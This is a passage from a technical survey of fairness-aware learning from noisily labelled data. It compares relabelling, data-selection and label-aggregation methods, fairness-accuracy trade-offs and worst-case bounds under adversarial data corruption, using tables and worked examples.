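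| | Synthetic | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.665 / 0.557 | 0.503 / 0.123 | 0.746 / 0.070 |
| Capped selection | 0.727 / 0.064 | 0.521 / 0.044 | 0.771 / 0.029 |
| FR-Train | 0.722 / 0.078 | 0.620 / 0.074 | 0.779 / 0.061 |

Capped selection matched FR-Train's accuracy on the synthetic data and had a smaller disparity on all three datasets. On COMPAS it was ten points less accurate, and its accuracy of 0.521 is so close to chance that its small disparity means little. On Adult, all three models are about as accurate as predicting the lower income bracket for everyone, so they have learned little.

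Roh and colleagues also tried trimming first and then applying either FairBatch or a fairness penalty. On the synthetic data, the disparities were 0.199 and 0.172, respectively, about three times that of capped selection. When all the flipped COMPAS labels came from one group, they were 0.315 and 0.436, compared with 0.084 for capped selection. These results and the FR-Train experiments both show that a cleaning step that ignores groups can leave a bias that a later fairness step does not remove.

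Most of the benefit on the synthetic data comes from the weights in step 3. Disparity there was 0.070 without the caps and 0.233 without the weights. On COMPAS, both the weights and the caps mattered, with disparities of 0.110 without the caps and 0.152 without the weights, compared with 0.044 for the full method. The method took about half as long to run as FR-Train on the synthetic data and slightly longer than FR-Train on COMPAS.

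### Relabelling: more correct labels, but not always fairer models

Instead of dropping a suspicious example, a trainer can change its label. This keeps small groups from shrinking and works with any model. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023) tested six existing relabelling methods, none of which takes account of groups.

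The researchers used nine public datasets with 312 to 15,111 records, treated the original labels as clean, and chose a binary feature as the sensitive attribute. The first type of noise gave each member of the chosen group a positive label with a given probability. The second also gave people outside the group negative labels with the same probability. They corrected the training labels with each method, fitted a logistic regression, and tested it on the original labels, the noisy labels and labels corrected by the same method.

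Ordering-Based Noise Correction (OBNC) recovered the original labels best. It trains an ensemble of classifiers and changes the labels that disagree most strongly with the ensemble's predictions. But models trained on the corrected labels had nearly the same accuracy and fairness as models trained on the noisy ones. A likely reason is that the ensemble learns from the same biased labels. If the records favour men throughout, a biased label fits the pattern the ensemble has learned, so the ensemble's predictions tend to match it.

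Clustering-Based Correction repeatedly groups similar records and gives each record the label that dominates its clusters. It produced the smallest false positive rate gaps, even at high noise rates, but predictive performance fell considerably. Hybrid Label Noise Correction, which also starts by clustering the records, gave the best balance between the two. It treats records whose labels match their cluster as correctly labelled, trains two very different models on them, and relabels another record only when both models predict the same label. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that their sensitive attributes were arbitrary, so the datasets may not resemble ones with real discrimination.

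On their third test set, where each method corrected the test labels itself, three of the six methods made the model look more accurate than it was on the original labels and, at high noise rates, slightly fairer. This is a reason not to use the same correction method to clean the training data and to evaluate the model, even when only noisy data is available.

### Fair-OBNC

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024), in *Fair-OBNC*, change OBNC so that it flips a label only if doing so brings the groups' shares of positive labels closer together. The method works in four steps:

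1. Train an ensemble on the observed labels, if desired without the sensitive attribute and features related to it.
2. Find the records that the ensemble contradicts and rank them by how strongly it does so. If 10 of 100 classifiers vote for the observed label, the margin is $(2\times10-100)/100=-0.8$.
3. Compute the overall share of positive labels, allow each group to differ from it by a tolerance $D$, and count how many labels each group must change to fall within that range.
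4. Go down the ranking and flip the labels that help, until the groups are within range, the number of flips reaches a set maximum, or the remaining margins are too weak.

(The formula for the count in step 3 has the wrong sign in one of its cases, but the algorithm and the text are correct.)

The Edinburgh records show the problem with step 3. Overall, 15.3% are labelled positive, so with a tolerance of 5% the shares for women (10.9%) and men (18.8%) must both end up between 14.5% and 16.0%. If the ensemble contradicted enough labels, the method would change about 18 women's labels to positive and about 17 men's to negative. But the routine test gave no false positives, so all 17 changes for men would be errors, and at least 38 of the 56 missed heart attacks among women would remain. Equal base rates are a reasonable assumption for these patients. The method goes wrong because it takes its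 target from the observed labels, which include too few positives.

The same thing happens in the researchers' own experiment. They used a dataset of bank account applications in which about 1% are fraudulent, with age 50 or over as the sensitive attribute. To make the groups identical, they shuffled the age column, and then flipped labels only among the older applicants. With 20% of both classes flipped, and results averaged over 50 random settings, the labels changed as follows:

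| Share of labels that are wrong | Before correction | After Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate applicants, 50 and over | 20% | 11.3% |
| Fraudulent applicants, 50 and over | 20% | 39.8% |
| Legitimate applicants, under 50 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fraudulent applicants, under 50 | 0% | 0% |
| All applicants | 10% | 7.7% |

Fair-OBNC removed nearly half of the false fraud labels among older applicants, but it also doubled the share of their real frauds recorded as legitimate. Among younger applicants, it labelled 3.7% of the legitimate ones as fraudulent, which is several times as many people as there were real frauds in that group. The noise had raised the overall share of fraud labels to about 11%, so the method raised the younger group's share towards that figure as well as lowering the older group's.

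The two alternatives did worse. Plain OBNC changed about 27% of all labels on average and left 18.8% wrong, more than were wrong before correction. Massaging, an older method that relabels the examples closest to a single model's decision boundary, left 10.2% wrong.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then trained a model on each corrected dataset, flagged the 1% of applications with the highest scores, and compared the two age groups' flagging rates. Averaged over the noise levels, Fair-OBNC raised the ratio of these rates by 150% compared with training on the noisy labels, but the model found slightly fewer frauds. Prevalence Sampling, which resamples the data so that both groups have the same share of positives, did about as well on fairness without changing any labels.

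### GFLC

*GFLC* (2025) adds information from similar records. It connects each record to its ten nearest neighbours and gives each a score:

$$\text{score}_i=0.2\,(1-M_i)+0.6\,L_i+0.2\,\Delta\text{DP}_i$$

- $M_i$ measures how confident a classifier is about record $i$, so uncertain records score higher. Fair-OBNC does the opposite and starts with the labels that its ensemble contradicts most confidently.
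- $L_i=\sum_j w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2$ adds up the connections to neighbours with a different label. The weights $w_{ij}$ start as inverse distances. Two rounds of a procedure called Ricci flow then strengthen links inside dense clusters and weaken links between clusters.
- $\Delta\text{DP}_i$ is the change in the ratio of the groups' positive rates if record $i$ changes its label.

GFLC calculates the number of flips as Fair-OBNC does, with a tolerance of 5%, so its target also comes from noisy records. It then flips the labels of the highest-scoring records. The fairness term is the same for all records with the same group and label, so it can only favour one group over the other, and a single flip among many thousands of records hardly changes the ratio. The neighbour term is also risky for small groups, because their members have more neighbours from other groups and so tend to score higher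 even when their labels are correct.

The experiment uses the same fraud data and noise as Fair-OBNC:

| AUC, clean test labels | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFLC | 0.874 | 0.843 | 0.799 |
| Fair-OBNC | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.752 |

The ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates stayed near 1 for GFLC at every decision threshold, while for Fair-OBNC it fell almost to zero at high thresholds. But GFLC ran with one fixed configuration, whereas the Fair-OBNC figures average 50 random ones, some of them presumably poor. The evaluation also covers only one dataset and doesn't include a model trained on uncorrected labels, so it is unclear how much GFLC's corrections help.

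### Selecting examples with a pre-trained model

A pre-trained model can replace a clean set. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) uses CLIP, the image-text model mentioned earlier, which can classify images without training on the task. At each step the method draws 320 images and selects 32 to train on. The basic score for selecting images is the current model's loss minus a fraction $\alpha$ of CLIP's loss on the same label.

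For example, with $\alpha=1$ and invented losses, an image that the current model has not yet learned might have a loss of 1.2 under the model and 0.2 under CLIP, for a score of 1.0. A mislabeled image has a high loss under both, say 2.3 and 2.0, and scores 0.3. An image that the model has already learned has a low loss under both and scores about zero. Training therefore concentrates on correctly labeled images that the model has not yet learned, whereas selecting by the model's loss alone would favor the mislabeled image.

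CLIP has its own biases, so the method borrows from peer loss and adjusts CLIP's loss by subtracting the average loss it would have on labels drawn from the other group. The paper's final formula, as printed, adds CLIP's loss instead of subtracting it, which would favour mislabeled images, but the earlier formula has the sign that fits the explanation.

The experiments used two sets of face photographs, LFW+a and CelebA, with 20% or 40% label noise. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then the demographic parity violation. RHO-LOSS, the parent method, trains its reference model on held-out data.

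| Dataset, label noise | CLIP alone | Random selection | RHO-LOSS | Fair data selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, 20% | 90.8 / 0.11 | 89.0 / 0.03 | 89.5 / 0.06 | 90.9 / 0.01 |
| LFW+a, 40% | 83.2 / 0.21 | 79.8 / 0.07 | 83.9 / 0.08 | 88.7 / 0.04 |
| CelebA, 20% | 62.2 / 0.60 | 82.0 / 0.29 | 80.5 / 0.22 | 86.5 / 0.21 |
| CelebA, 40% | 61.6 / 0.61 | 81.0 / 0.31 | 79.7 / 0.28 | 85.2 / 0.20 |

Fair data selection had the best or equal best result in every row, and the gain in accuracy was largest at 40% noise. On CelebA, fair data selection worked well even though CLIP alone was only 62% accurate, but its gap in true positive rates at 40% noise was still 0.35, slightly worse than CLIP's 0.33. The experiments used only symmetric noise, so they don't cover the group-dependent case, and the comparison includes no method that uses a corrected loss or a fairness constraint.

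### Combining several labels for each person

Sometimes several people label the same case, as when moderators judge whether a comment is toxic. The usual remedy for individual errors is a majority vote. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) studies how this vote affects the gap in positive rates between groups.

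As the number of annotators grows, the gap in the majority label approaches the gap in the clean labels exponentially fast, provided that enough annotators are reliable. If the reliable ones are each right at least 80% of the time and the others may always be wrong, more than 62.5% of the annotators must be reliable. If the reliable ones are right only 60% of the time, the required share rises to 83%.

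With few annotators, a majority vote can increase a shared bias. Suppose that seven annotators independently judge borderline cases, and each gives a positive label to 55% of group A and 45% of group B. Each annotator has a gap of 10 points. The majority label is positive for 61% of group A and 39% of group B, a gap of 22 points. Voting removes random variation, but here what remains is the bias they have in common. Singer and colleagues prove that the majority's gap is at most

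$$\frac{0.47}{\sqrt{V}}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_r,\qquad V=\min_z\ \sum_{r=1}^{R} l_r(z)\big(1-l_r(z)\big)$$

where $\Delta_r$ is annotator $r$'s own gap and $l_r(z)$ is the share of group $z$ that this annotator labels positive. For the seven annotators the bound is 25 points, close to the actual 22. If all annotators have the same bias, the bound grows with the square root of their number. The "clean" validation sets for FR-Train combined up to 11 answers in a similar way, so they could have had this problem too.

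The paper's own method, FairCrowd, adjusts the combined label afterwards. It estimates each person's chance of a positive clean label from the annotations and applies a separate threshold to each group. For two groups of equal size, the thresholds are $0.5+\beta$ and $0.5-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the smallest shift that brings the gap within the tolerance. Seven votes can give only eight vote shares, so moving a threshold can take the gap from too large to smaller than necessary. FairCrowd therefore assigns labels at random, with calculated probabilities, to people exactly on the threshold. Singer and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on synthetic data and on the real datasets Crowd Judgement and Jigsaw Toxicity. The guarantee covers only demographic parity, so the method will also remove a gap that exists in the clean labels.

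### Clean data, clean fractions and substitutes

Fair-OBNC and GFLC assume equal base rates instead of using clean data. The fourth section describes the risk of this assumption. The table lists what a user must supply for each method.

| Method | Clean set | Known clean fraction | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR-Train | needed, about 5% of the training data | not needed | group of each person |
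| ITLM | not needed | needed | none |
| Capped selection | not needed | needed | group of each person |
| OBNC | not needed | not needed | number of labels to change |
| Fair-OBNC | not needed | not needed | groups, tolerance, maximum number of flips |
| GFLC | not needed | not needed | groups, tolerance |
| Fair data selection | not needed | not needed | groups, a pre-trained model suited to the data |
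| FairCrowd | not needed | not needed | groups, several labels per person |

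## When parity, accuracy and noise tolerance conflict

Several of the methods above assume that the groups have equal clean base rates. Under that assumption, parity and accuracy can be compatible, and a fairness constraint may even correct some label errors. When the clean base rates differ, parity can reduce accuracy even if every label is correct.

### What parity costs when every label is correct

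Suppose groups A and B have 50 people each. Features sort people into five types, with ten people of each type in each group. These invented figures give the chance that a person of each type is a clean positive:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Group B | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The most accurate classifier flags every type with a chance above one half, so it flags 60% of A and 20% of B, with an expected error rate of 23.5%. Reversing its decision about a person whose chance is $p$ adds $|2p-1|$ expected errors, so reversing decisions about people near one half adds the fewest errors. Demographic parity can be reached with the fewest added errors by flagging 40% of each group, which means dropping type 3 in A (0.2 added errors per person) and adding type 2 in B (0.1 added errors per person).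 This raises the error rate to 26.5%.

The new classifier still applies a threshold, but a different one in each group. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, prove that the best classifier under a fairness constraint always has this form, with a threshold that can vary from person to person. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, write the thresholds for demographic parity as

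$$\frac12+\frac{\lambda}{2g_z}\ \text{ in the group with the higher positive rate},\qquad \frac12-\frac{\lambda}{2g_z}\ \text{ in the other}$$

where $g_z$ is the group's share of the population and a larger $\lambda$ enforces parity more strictly. With equal groups and $\lambda=0.12$, the thresholds are 0.62 and 0.38, which solve the example. If one group is a tenth of the population, its threshold moves nine times as far as the other group's, because changing a few decisions there moves its rate a long way.

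A classifier that doesn't see the group has to adjust each person's threshold according to their probability of belonging to each group. The accuracy lost to fairness therefore depends on what Menon and Williamson call the alignment between the target and the sensitive attribute. Parity doesn't reduce accuracy if the features reveal nothing about the group, but it can reduce accuracy a lot if the features that predict the outcome also predict the group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the threshold result to several sensitive attributes at once.

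Equal opportunity often reduces accuracy less than parity does, since a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates. Jiang and Nachum measured the accuracy lost under each criterion in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, using the reweighting method described below. They measured fairness violations by comparing a group with the whole population.

| Dataset | Error, no constraint | Demographic parity violation | Error | Equal opportunity violation | Error |
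|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.4% | 0.035 → 0.006 | 9.6% | 0.145 → 0.043 | 9.5% |
| Adult | 14.2% | 0.117 → 0.004 | 16.5% | 0.120 → 0.009 | 14.5% |
| German credit | 24.9% | 0.077 → 0.014 | 25.2% | 0.112 → 0.066 | 25.5% |
| COMPAS | 31.5% | 0.205 → 0.016 | 35.4% | 0.237 → 0.077 | 33.6% |
| Communities and Crime | 11.6% | 0.421 → 0.011 | 30.1% | 0.551 → 0.083 | 26.9% |

Enforcing demographic parity lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on the bank data and by 18 points on Communities and Crime, where the initial violation is largest. Accuracy here is measured against the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased against a group, some of the fair model's predictions that are counted as errors may be correct.

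### When a constraint recovers the right classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked when training on biased records under a fairness constraint produces the classifier that is most accurate on clean labels. They make three assumptions:

- The best classifier flags the same share of both groups and is wrong about a share $e$ of each group, at random. The groups therefore have equal base rates.
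- Group A's records are correct.
- Group B, a share $r$ of the population, has faulty records. Clean positives stay in the data with probability $k_+$ and clean negatives with probability $k_-$. A share $\epsilon$ of the remaining positives have negative labels.

Suppose A has 400 people and B has 200, the best classifier flags half of each group, $e=0.1$, nobody is missing from the data, and half of B's positives are mislabeled as negative. Of the 100 people in B whom the best classifier flags, 90 are actually positive but only 45 are labeled positive. Because the other 55 are labeled negative, ordinary training flags nobody in B.

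Equal opportunity prevents this. The best classifier satisfies the constraint even on the faulty records, because B's errors fall at random among its clean positives and leave the TPR at 0.90. Under the constraint, a classifier that flagged nobody in B would also have to flag nobody in A, which would remove 10 disagreements with the records in B but add 160 in A. Training therefore keeps the best classifier.

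In general, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier when both of these hold:

$$(1-r)(1-2e)+r\big[(1-e)(1-2\epsilon)k_+-e\,k_-\big]>0$$
$$(1-r)(1-2e)+r\big[(1-e)k_--e(1-2\epsilon)k_+\big]>0$$

The best classifier fits the records better than flagging nobody does under the first condition, and better than flagging everybody does under the second. If B is at most a quarter of the population, both conditions hold for any $e$ below one third, however biased the records are. If B is at most a third, $e$ must be below one quarter for both to hold regardless of bias.

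The other remedies they considered work in fewer cases. Reweighting here means giving B's positives more weight until their share matches A's.

| Fault in B's records | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives labelled negative | recovers | fails | recovers | recovers |
| Positives missing | recovers | recovers | fails | recovers |
| Both, with negatives possibly missing too | recovers | fails | fails | can fail |

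The table differs from the paper in one cell. Blum and Stangl say demographic parity fails in the first row too, but their argument applies only when people are missing from the data. Mislabelling removes nobody, so the best classifier still flags equal shares of both groups, and the condition for recovering it is the same as for equal opportunity.

Reweighting can fail in the last row because two faults can offset each other in the recorded share of positives. Suppose a quarter of each group is truly positive, so 80 people in B include 20 positives and 60 negatives. If two-thirds of those negatives are missing from the records and half of the positives are labeled negative, the records show 10 positives and 30 negatives. The share of positives is then the same as in A, so reweighting changes nothing.

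### Where the recovery argument fails

Blum and Stangl's model has only two kinds of people, with a chance of being positive of either $1-e$ or $e$. Real chances vary continuously, and then the constraint repairs only part of the damage. Suppose both groups have the same spread of chances and the records miss a share $\epsilon$ of B's positives. Equal opportunity forces one threshold on both groups, and the one that agrees best with the records is

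$$t=\frac{1}{2(1-r\epsilon)}$$

With $r=1/3$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, this is 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5. The constraint helps B a great deal, because training would otherwise flag nobody in B. But it also raises A's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 and turns away people the model should accept, the side effect that Liao and Naghizadeh found.

The argument also fails when base rates truly differ. With $e=0.1$, a classifier that flags half of A has a TPR of 0.90 there. If the best classifier flags only a fifth of B, its TPR in B is $0.18/0.26=0.69$. It violates equal opportunity by 21 points on clean labels, so a learner that enforces the constraint cannot choose it. The argument also depends on errors being random. If the missed positives are the milder cases, as in the Edinburgh records, the observed TPR is no longer correct.

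Jiang and Nachum model bias differently. They suppose that a labeller tries to be accurate but is biased against a group, so the recorded chances of a positive label are as close as possible to the true ones for that amount of bias. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. In the form their algorithm uses, this bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in the group. With a factor of one third, a 90% chance becomes 75%, 50% becomes 25%, and 10% becomes about 4%.

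To undo this, the trainer gives the group's positive records three times the weight of its negative ones. Nobody knows the factor in advance, so the algorithm finds it by repeatedly training a model, comparing the group's positive rate with the overall rate and adjusting the weights. The experiments use 100 rounds.

Random errors don't have this form. If the records miss half of a group's positives at random, the three chances become 45%, 25% and 5%, and the weights turn them into 71%, 50% and 14%. These probabilities are wrong, but decisions at a threshold of 0.5 are still right. When both groups have the same distribution of chances, reweighting only the disadvantaged group also keeps the other group's threshold at 0.5, whereas the constraint moves it.

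The clearest test used the MNIST handwritten digits. Jiang and Nachum relabelled a random 20% of the training images as "2" and required the model to predict "2" at the true rate of 10%. Accuracy on clean test labels was 88.18% with no correction, 94.05% with a conventional constrained method, 97.00% with reweighting and 97.85% after training on the true labels. This shows that reweighting works when the target is right, but a lender or a hospital doesn't know the true base rates needed to set it.

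### Scoring models on the right labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) used simulations in *Unlocking Fairness* to show how much the test labels matter. They generated some datasets with a clean label that didn't depend on the group and an observed label biased against one group. They also treated the COMPAS records as clean, added bias, and removed test examples until both groups had the same base rate.

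Some of the fair classifiers looked less accurate than an ordinary one when scored on the biased labels but were more accurate when scored on the clean labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of bias. The minimax method presented at ICML 2026 produced a similar result on semi-synthetic data.

Wick and colleagues built equal base rates into these tests, and they acknowledge that the idea can seem circular. The result isn't automatic, though, because a random classifier is also fair. When they ran the test on COMPAS without equalising the base rates, enforcing parity lowered accuracy at first and raised it only once the label bias was large enough.

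Selection bias produced a different failure. The researchers kept label bias at 20% and removed more and more of the disadvantaged group's positives from the training data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to that group, while two standard fair methods overcorrected and became unfair to the other one. Overcorrection is what Blum and Stangl's analysis of missing positives predicts for demographic parity, because a group that has lost half its positives should have a lower positive rate in the training data. Wick and colleagues' own method avoided the problem by measuring parity on unlabelled data, with this penalty added to the loss:

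$$C=\big(\bar p_{\text{disadvantaged}}-\bar p_{\text{other}}\big)^2$$

Here $\bar p$ is a group's average predicted chance of being positive. The unlabelled data came from the full population, so the missing positives didn't affect it.

### Corruption by an adversary

All of these recovery results assume that errors follow a simple rule. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) instead assume that an adversary controls each training record with probability $\alpha$. The adversary knows the learning algorithm and the population, and can change the features, group and label of the records it controls to anything.

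They prove that for any learning algorithm there is a population on which, with probability at least one half, the result is worse than the best available classifier by at least

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},\,2P_0P_1\Big\}\ \text{in error}\quad\text{and}\quad\min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)},\,1\Big\}\ \text{in demographic parity}$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the shares of the smaller and larger group. With 1% of the records corrupted, the bounds are:

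| Smaller group's share | Extra error | Extra demographic parity violation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 1.0 point | 5.6 points |
| 2% | 1.0 point | 25.8 points |
| 0.5% | 1.0 point | 100 points |

A simplified version of the proof shows why small groups suffer most. In a population of 1,000 people, 100 belong to the minority. The population includes two unusual kinds of people, five of each. In one possible world, the first kind are qualified minority members and the second kind are unqualified majority members. In the other, this is reversed. The adversary controls 1% of the data and uses it to add copies of these ten people with group and label swapped, which makes the data identical in the two worlds. The learner must choose between a classifier that accepts the first kind and one that accepts the second, and its choice is wrong in at least one of the worlds,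 however much data it has. That mistake affects 1% of the population but 5% of the minority.

Konstantinov and Lampert also show that the adversary can sometimes force a classifier that is as accurate as possible but has an extra parity violation of $\alpha/(2P_0)$, which monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal. For equal opportunity, the bound depends instead on the share of the population who are clean positives in the smaller group, which is smaller than $P_0$.

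No method can do much better than the bounds in the worst case. With enough data, minimising the error plus $\lambda$ times the violation on the corrupted records comes within a constant factor of them. But the proof uses a specially built set of two classifiers. If the learner can also choose a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, it can always achieve perfect fairness, though that classifier is of little use.

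### Randomised classifiers

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner add randomness. For each group, the classifier follows its usual rule with probability $1-p$ and otherwise flags the person with probability $q$. The learner chooses $p$ and $q$ so that the groups' rates match on the corrupted data. Without this randomness, a learner that must look exactly fair on that data may have to reject a good classifier because the adversary has made it look slightly unfair.

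For demographic parity, the loss of accuracy is then only of order $\alpha$, the same as for learning with no fairness rule. In a group that makes up a share $g$ of the population, the adversary can shift the apparent positive rate by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)g+\alpha}$$

For a group with 5% of the population and $\alpha=1\%$, the shift is 17 percentage points. The learner can cancel it by randomly changing about 17% of its decisions in that group, which affects 0.8% of the whole population.

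This protects overall accuracy but not the small group. Blum and colleagues require the rates to match on the corrupted data, not the clean data. In the example, the small group's real positive rate may end up 17 percentage points from where it should be, and one in six of its members gets a random decision. They acknowledge that the learner can keep the best overall accuracy while almost all the information about the small group is lost.

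The worst-case loss depends heavily on the fairness rule:

| Rule | Worst-case loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | order $\alpha$ |
| Calibration within groups | order $\alpha$ |
| Equal opportunity | order $\sqrt\alpha$ |
| Equalized odds | constant |
| Predictive parity (flagged people are equally often positive in each group) | constant |

Equal opportunity is harder than demographic parity because randomly flagging more people to raise a TPR also flags many negatives. Suppose the best classifier finds 95% of positives in both groups, and the adversary makes the small group's rate look like 90%. To raise it back to 95% at random, the learner has to flag half of everyone it had rejected in that group, most of them clean negatives. It can instead lower the other group's TPR to 90%. The first option lowers accuracy by up to about $g$ and the second by about $\alpha/g$, so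 the adversary does most damage when the two are equal, at $g=\sqrt\alpha$. With 1% corruption, the worst case is a group with 10% of the population, and the accuracy loss is on the order of ten points, ignoring constants.

An adversary who controls about as many records as the small group contains can make a classifier trained under equalized odds useless. The adversary copies each member's record with the opposite label. The group's recorded positives and negatives then look identical, so every classifier's TPR equals its FPR on that group. Equalized odds requires the same in the larger group.

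### Why random errors and adversaries lead to opposite conclusions

Blum and Stangl found that a fairness constraint can correct for biased data, but results on malicious noise show that such a constraint can also amplify a small amount of corruption. The difference is partly due to what is corrupted. Label flips don't change features or group membership, so they can't distort the measurement of demographic parity, but an adversary who adds fake members to a group can.

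The effect of corruption also depends on how concentrated it is in one group. In a dataset of 10,000 records with 200 people from group B, randomly flipping 1% of the labels changes about two labels in B. An adversary who controls 1% of the records can replace them all with invented members of B, who then make up a third of the group.

Random errors also keep a fixed relation between the clean and observed rates. A trainer who knows the noise rates can invert this relation to estimate the clean rates, and more data makes the estimate more precise. The adversary makes two different populations produce identical data, so the trainer cannot recover the clean rates from the data.

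Finally, the fairness constraint lets each group's data affect the classifier for the other. In Blum and Stangl's model, group A's correct records help correct the classifier for group B, especially when B is small. But when an adversary corrupts one group's records, those records make the classifier less accurate for everyone else, and a small B is the easiest to corrupt.

Real label errors usually fall between the two models. Blum and colleagues suggest studying Massart noise, in which the chance of an error varies from person to person but stays below a limit. Konstantinov and Lampert recommend stricter data collection, and note that a trusted authority could check a small random subset to estimate how much of the data is corrupted.

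### A fairness penalty for noisy images

In image recognition, some researchers use a fairness penalty purely to improve accuracy. The data are often "long-tailed", with many images of a few classes and few of the rest, and the labels are often wrong. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data via Fairness Regularizer* that standard methods for handling label noise help some classes and hurt others. On one image set, label smoothing left the hardest classes with almost no correct predictions, while peer loss tended to reduce accuracy on the easiest ones.

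Their remedy, which they first published in 2023 as *Fairness Improves Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data*, adds a penalty to any training loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\,P\big(f(x)=\tilde y\mid G=i\big)-P\big(f(x)=\tilde y\big)\Big|$$

The penalty grows with the gap between each sub-population's accuracy and the overall accuracy. The sub-populations $G$ are clusters of similar images, or one large and one small set, rather than social groups. Wei and colleagues keep $\lambda$ fixed instead of raising it until the gaps close, because the easiest way to close them is to lower accuracy on the easy images.

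The table shows test accuracy for ordinary cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, image sets with 10 and 100 classes. The noise spreads wrong labels evenly over the other classes, and the imbalance ratio is the ratio between the sizes of the largest and smallest classes.

| Dataset, wrong labels, imbalance | No penalty | Penalty, clusters | Penalty, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20%, 10 to 1 | 80.70 | 81.19 | 81.64 |
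| CIFAR-10, 50%, 100 to 1 | 36.44 | 45.63 | 46.33 |
| CIFAR-100, 20%, 10 to 1 | 46.02 | 46.33 | 47.70 |
| CIFAR-100, 50%, 100 to 1 | 4.76 | 15.39 | 19.10 |

The largest gain is partly due to a weak baseline. With the same amount of noise and imbalance on CIFAR-100, but wrong labels that favour the common classes, plain training reached 13.87% accuracy, and the penalty raised it to between 15% and 16%. The penalty sometimes lowers accuracy: on CIFAR-10 with 50% even noise and 100-to-1 imbalance, adding it to logit adjustment, a method for unbalanced classes, reduced accuracy from 27.32% to about 22%.

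Clothing1M, a large set of clothing images with real labelling errors, is a more realistic test. The penalty improved all six training methods at the default setting, $\lambda=1$, but the gains were only 0.03 to 0.31 percentage points (72.68% to 72.99% for cross-entropy) and could be due to chance.

Parity and accuracy don't conflict in the CIFAR tests, because the test sets contain equal numbers of each class, so better results on rare classes raise the average. The penalty measures accuracy against observed labels, so it would have the same fault as B-FARL's fairness term if one group's labels were wrong more often. Wei and colleagues didn't test noise that differs between social groups.

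### Estimating the best achievable trade-off

If enforcing parity lowers a model's accuracy by three points, it is useful to know whether a better method could lose less. In November 2026, Sharma and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the smallest possible loss without training a classifier. It needs only each person's group and soft label, which is the probability that the person's label is positive given their features.

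1. Split the soft labels into two parts. Use the first to estimate the groups' shares of the population and, for equal opportunity, their shares of positives.
2. Pick a value of $\lambda$ and compute each group's threshold, using the formula given earlier in this section for demographic parity.
3. On the second part, apply the thresholds. A person with soft label $c$ adds $1-c$ expected errors if flagged and $c$ if not. Compute the violation in the same way.
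4. Repeat for other values of $\lambda$, halving the search range each time, to trace the curve from the most accurate classifier to the fairest.

Applied to the example with five types of people, this gives 23.5% error with no constraint and 26.5% at parity, so a trainer who loses three points there can't do better. The researchers prove that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, provided the soft labels are clean. (The proof also assumes that chances vary smoothly, unlike in the example.)

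Label noise can distort the curve considerably. Suppose the records miss 30% of group B's positives at random, and the soft labels come from those records. B's estimated chances become 0.56, 0.315, 0.21, 0.14 and 0.07. The method would then estimate the error at 22.8% with no constraint and 28.5% at parity, so parity appears to add 5.7 percentage points to the error instead of 3.0, even though the classifier at parity flags the same people as before.

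Sharma and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, on CIFAR-10 images labelled by several people, and on Adult, where they took soft labels from a logistic regression. They describe the Adult soft labels as noisy. At every level of unfairness, their curve showed lower error than all the fair training methods they compared except MIFPO, which computes a different lower bound that may be impossible for any classifier to reach.

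The Adult result doesn't show that the curve is right, because the method takes the soft labels as true probabilities. An overconfident model makes the limit look lower than it is. If the model gives someone a 90% chance when the true chance is 70%, the estimate counts 0.1 expected errors instead of 0.3. A logistic regression trained on biased records would also pass their bias on to the curve. Sharma and colleagues leave the extension to noisy soft labels for future work.

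## Setting the weights when the objectives conflict

When parity and accuracy conflict, somebody has to choose how much of one to give up for the other. Training methods take that choice as a number, such as a weight, a tolerance or a search score. With some kinds of number, no value will produce certain models. Noisy data adds a further difficulty because the number then applies to measurements that are wrong.

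### Dominance and the Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model dominates. Suppose a trainer has these three classifiers, with invented figures:

| | Error | Fairness violation |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Model C | 0.20 | 0.02 |

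Each step down the table lowers the violation and raises the error, so no model dominates another and all three are on the front.

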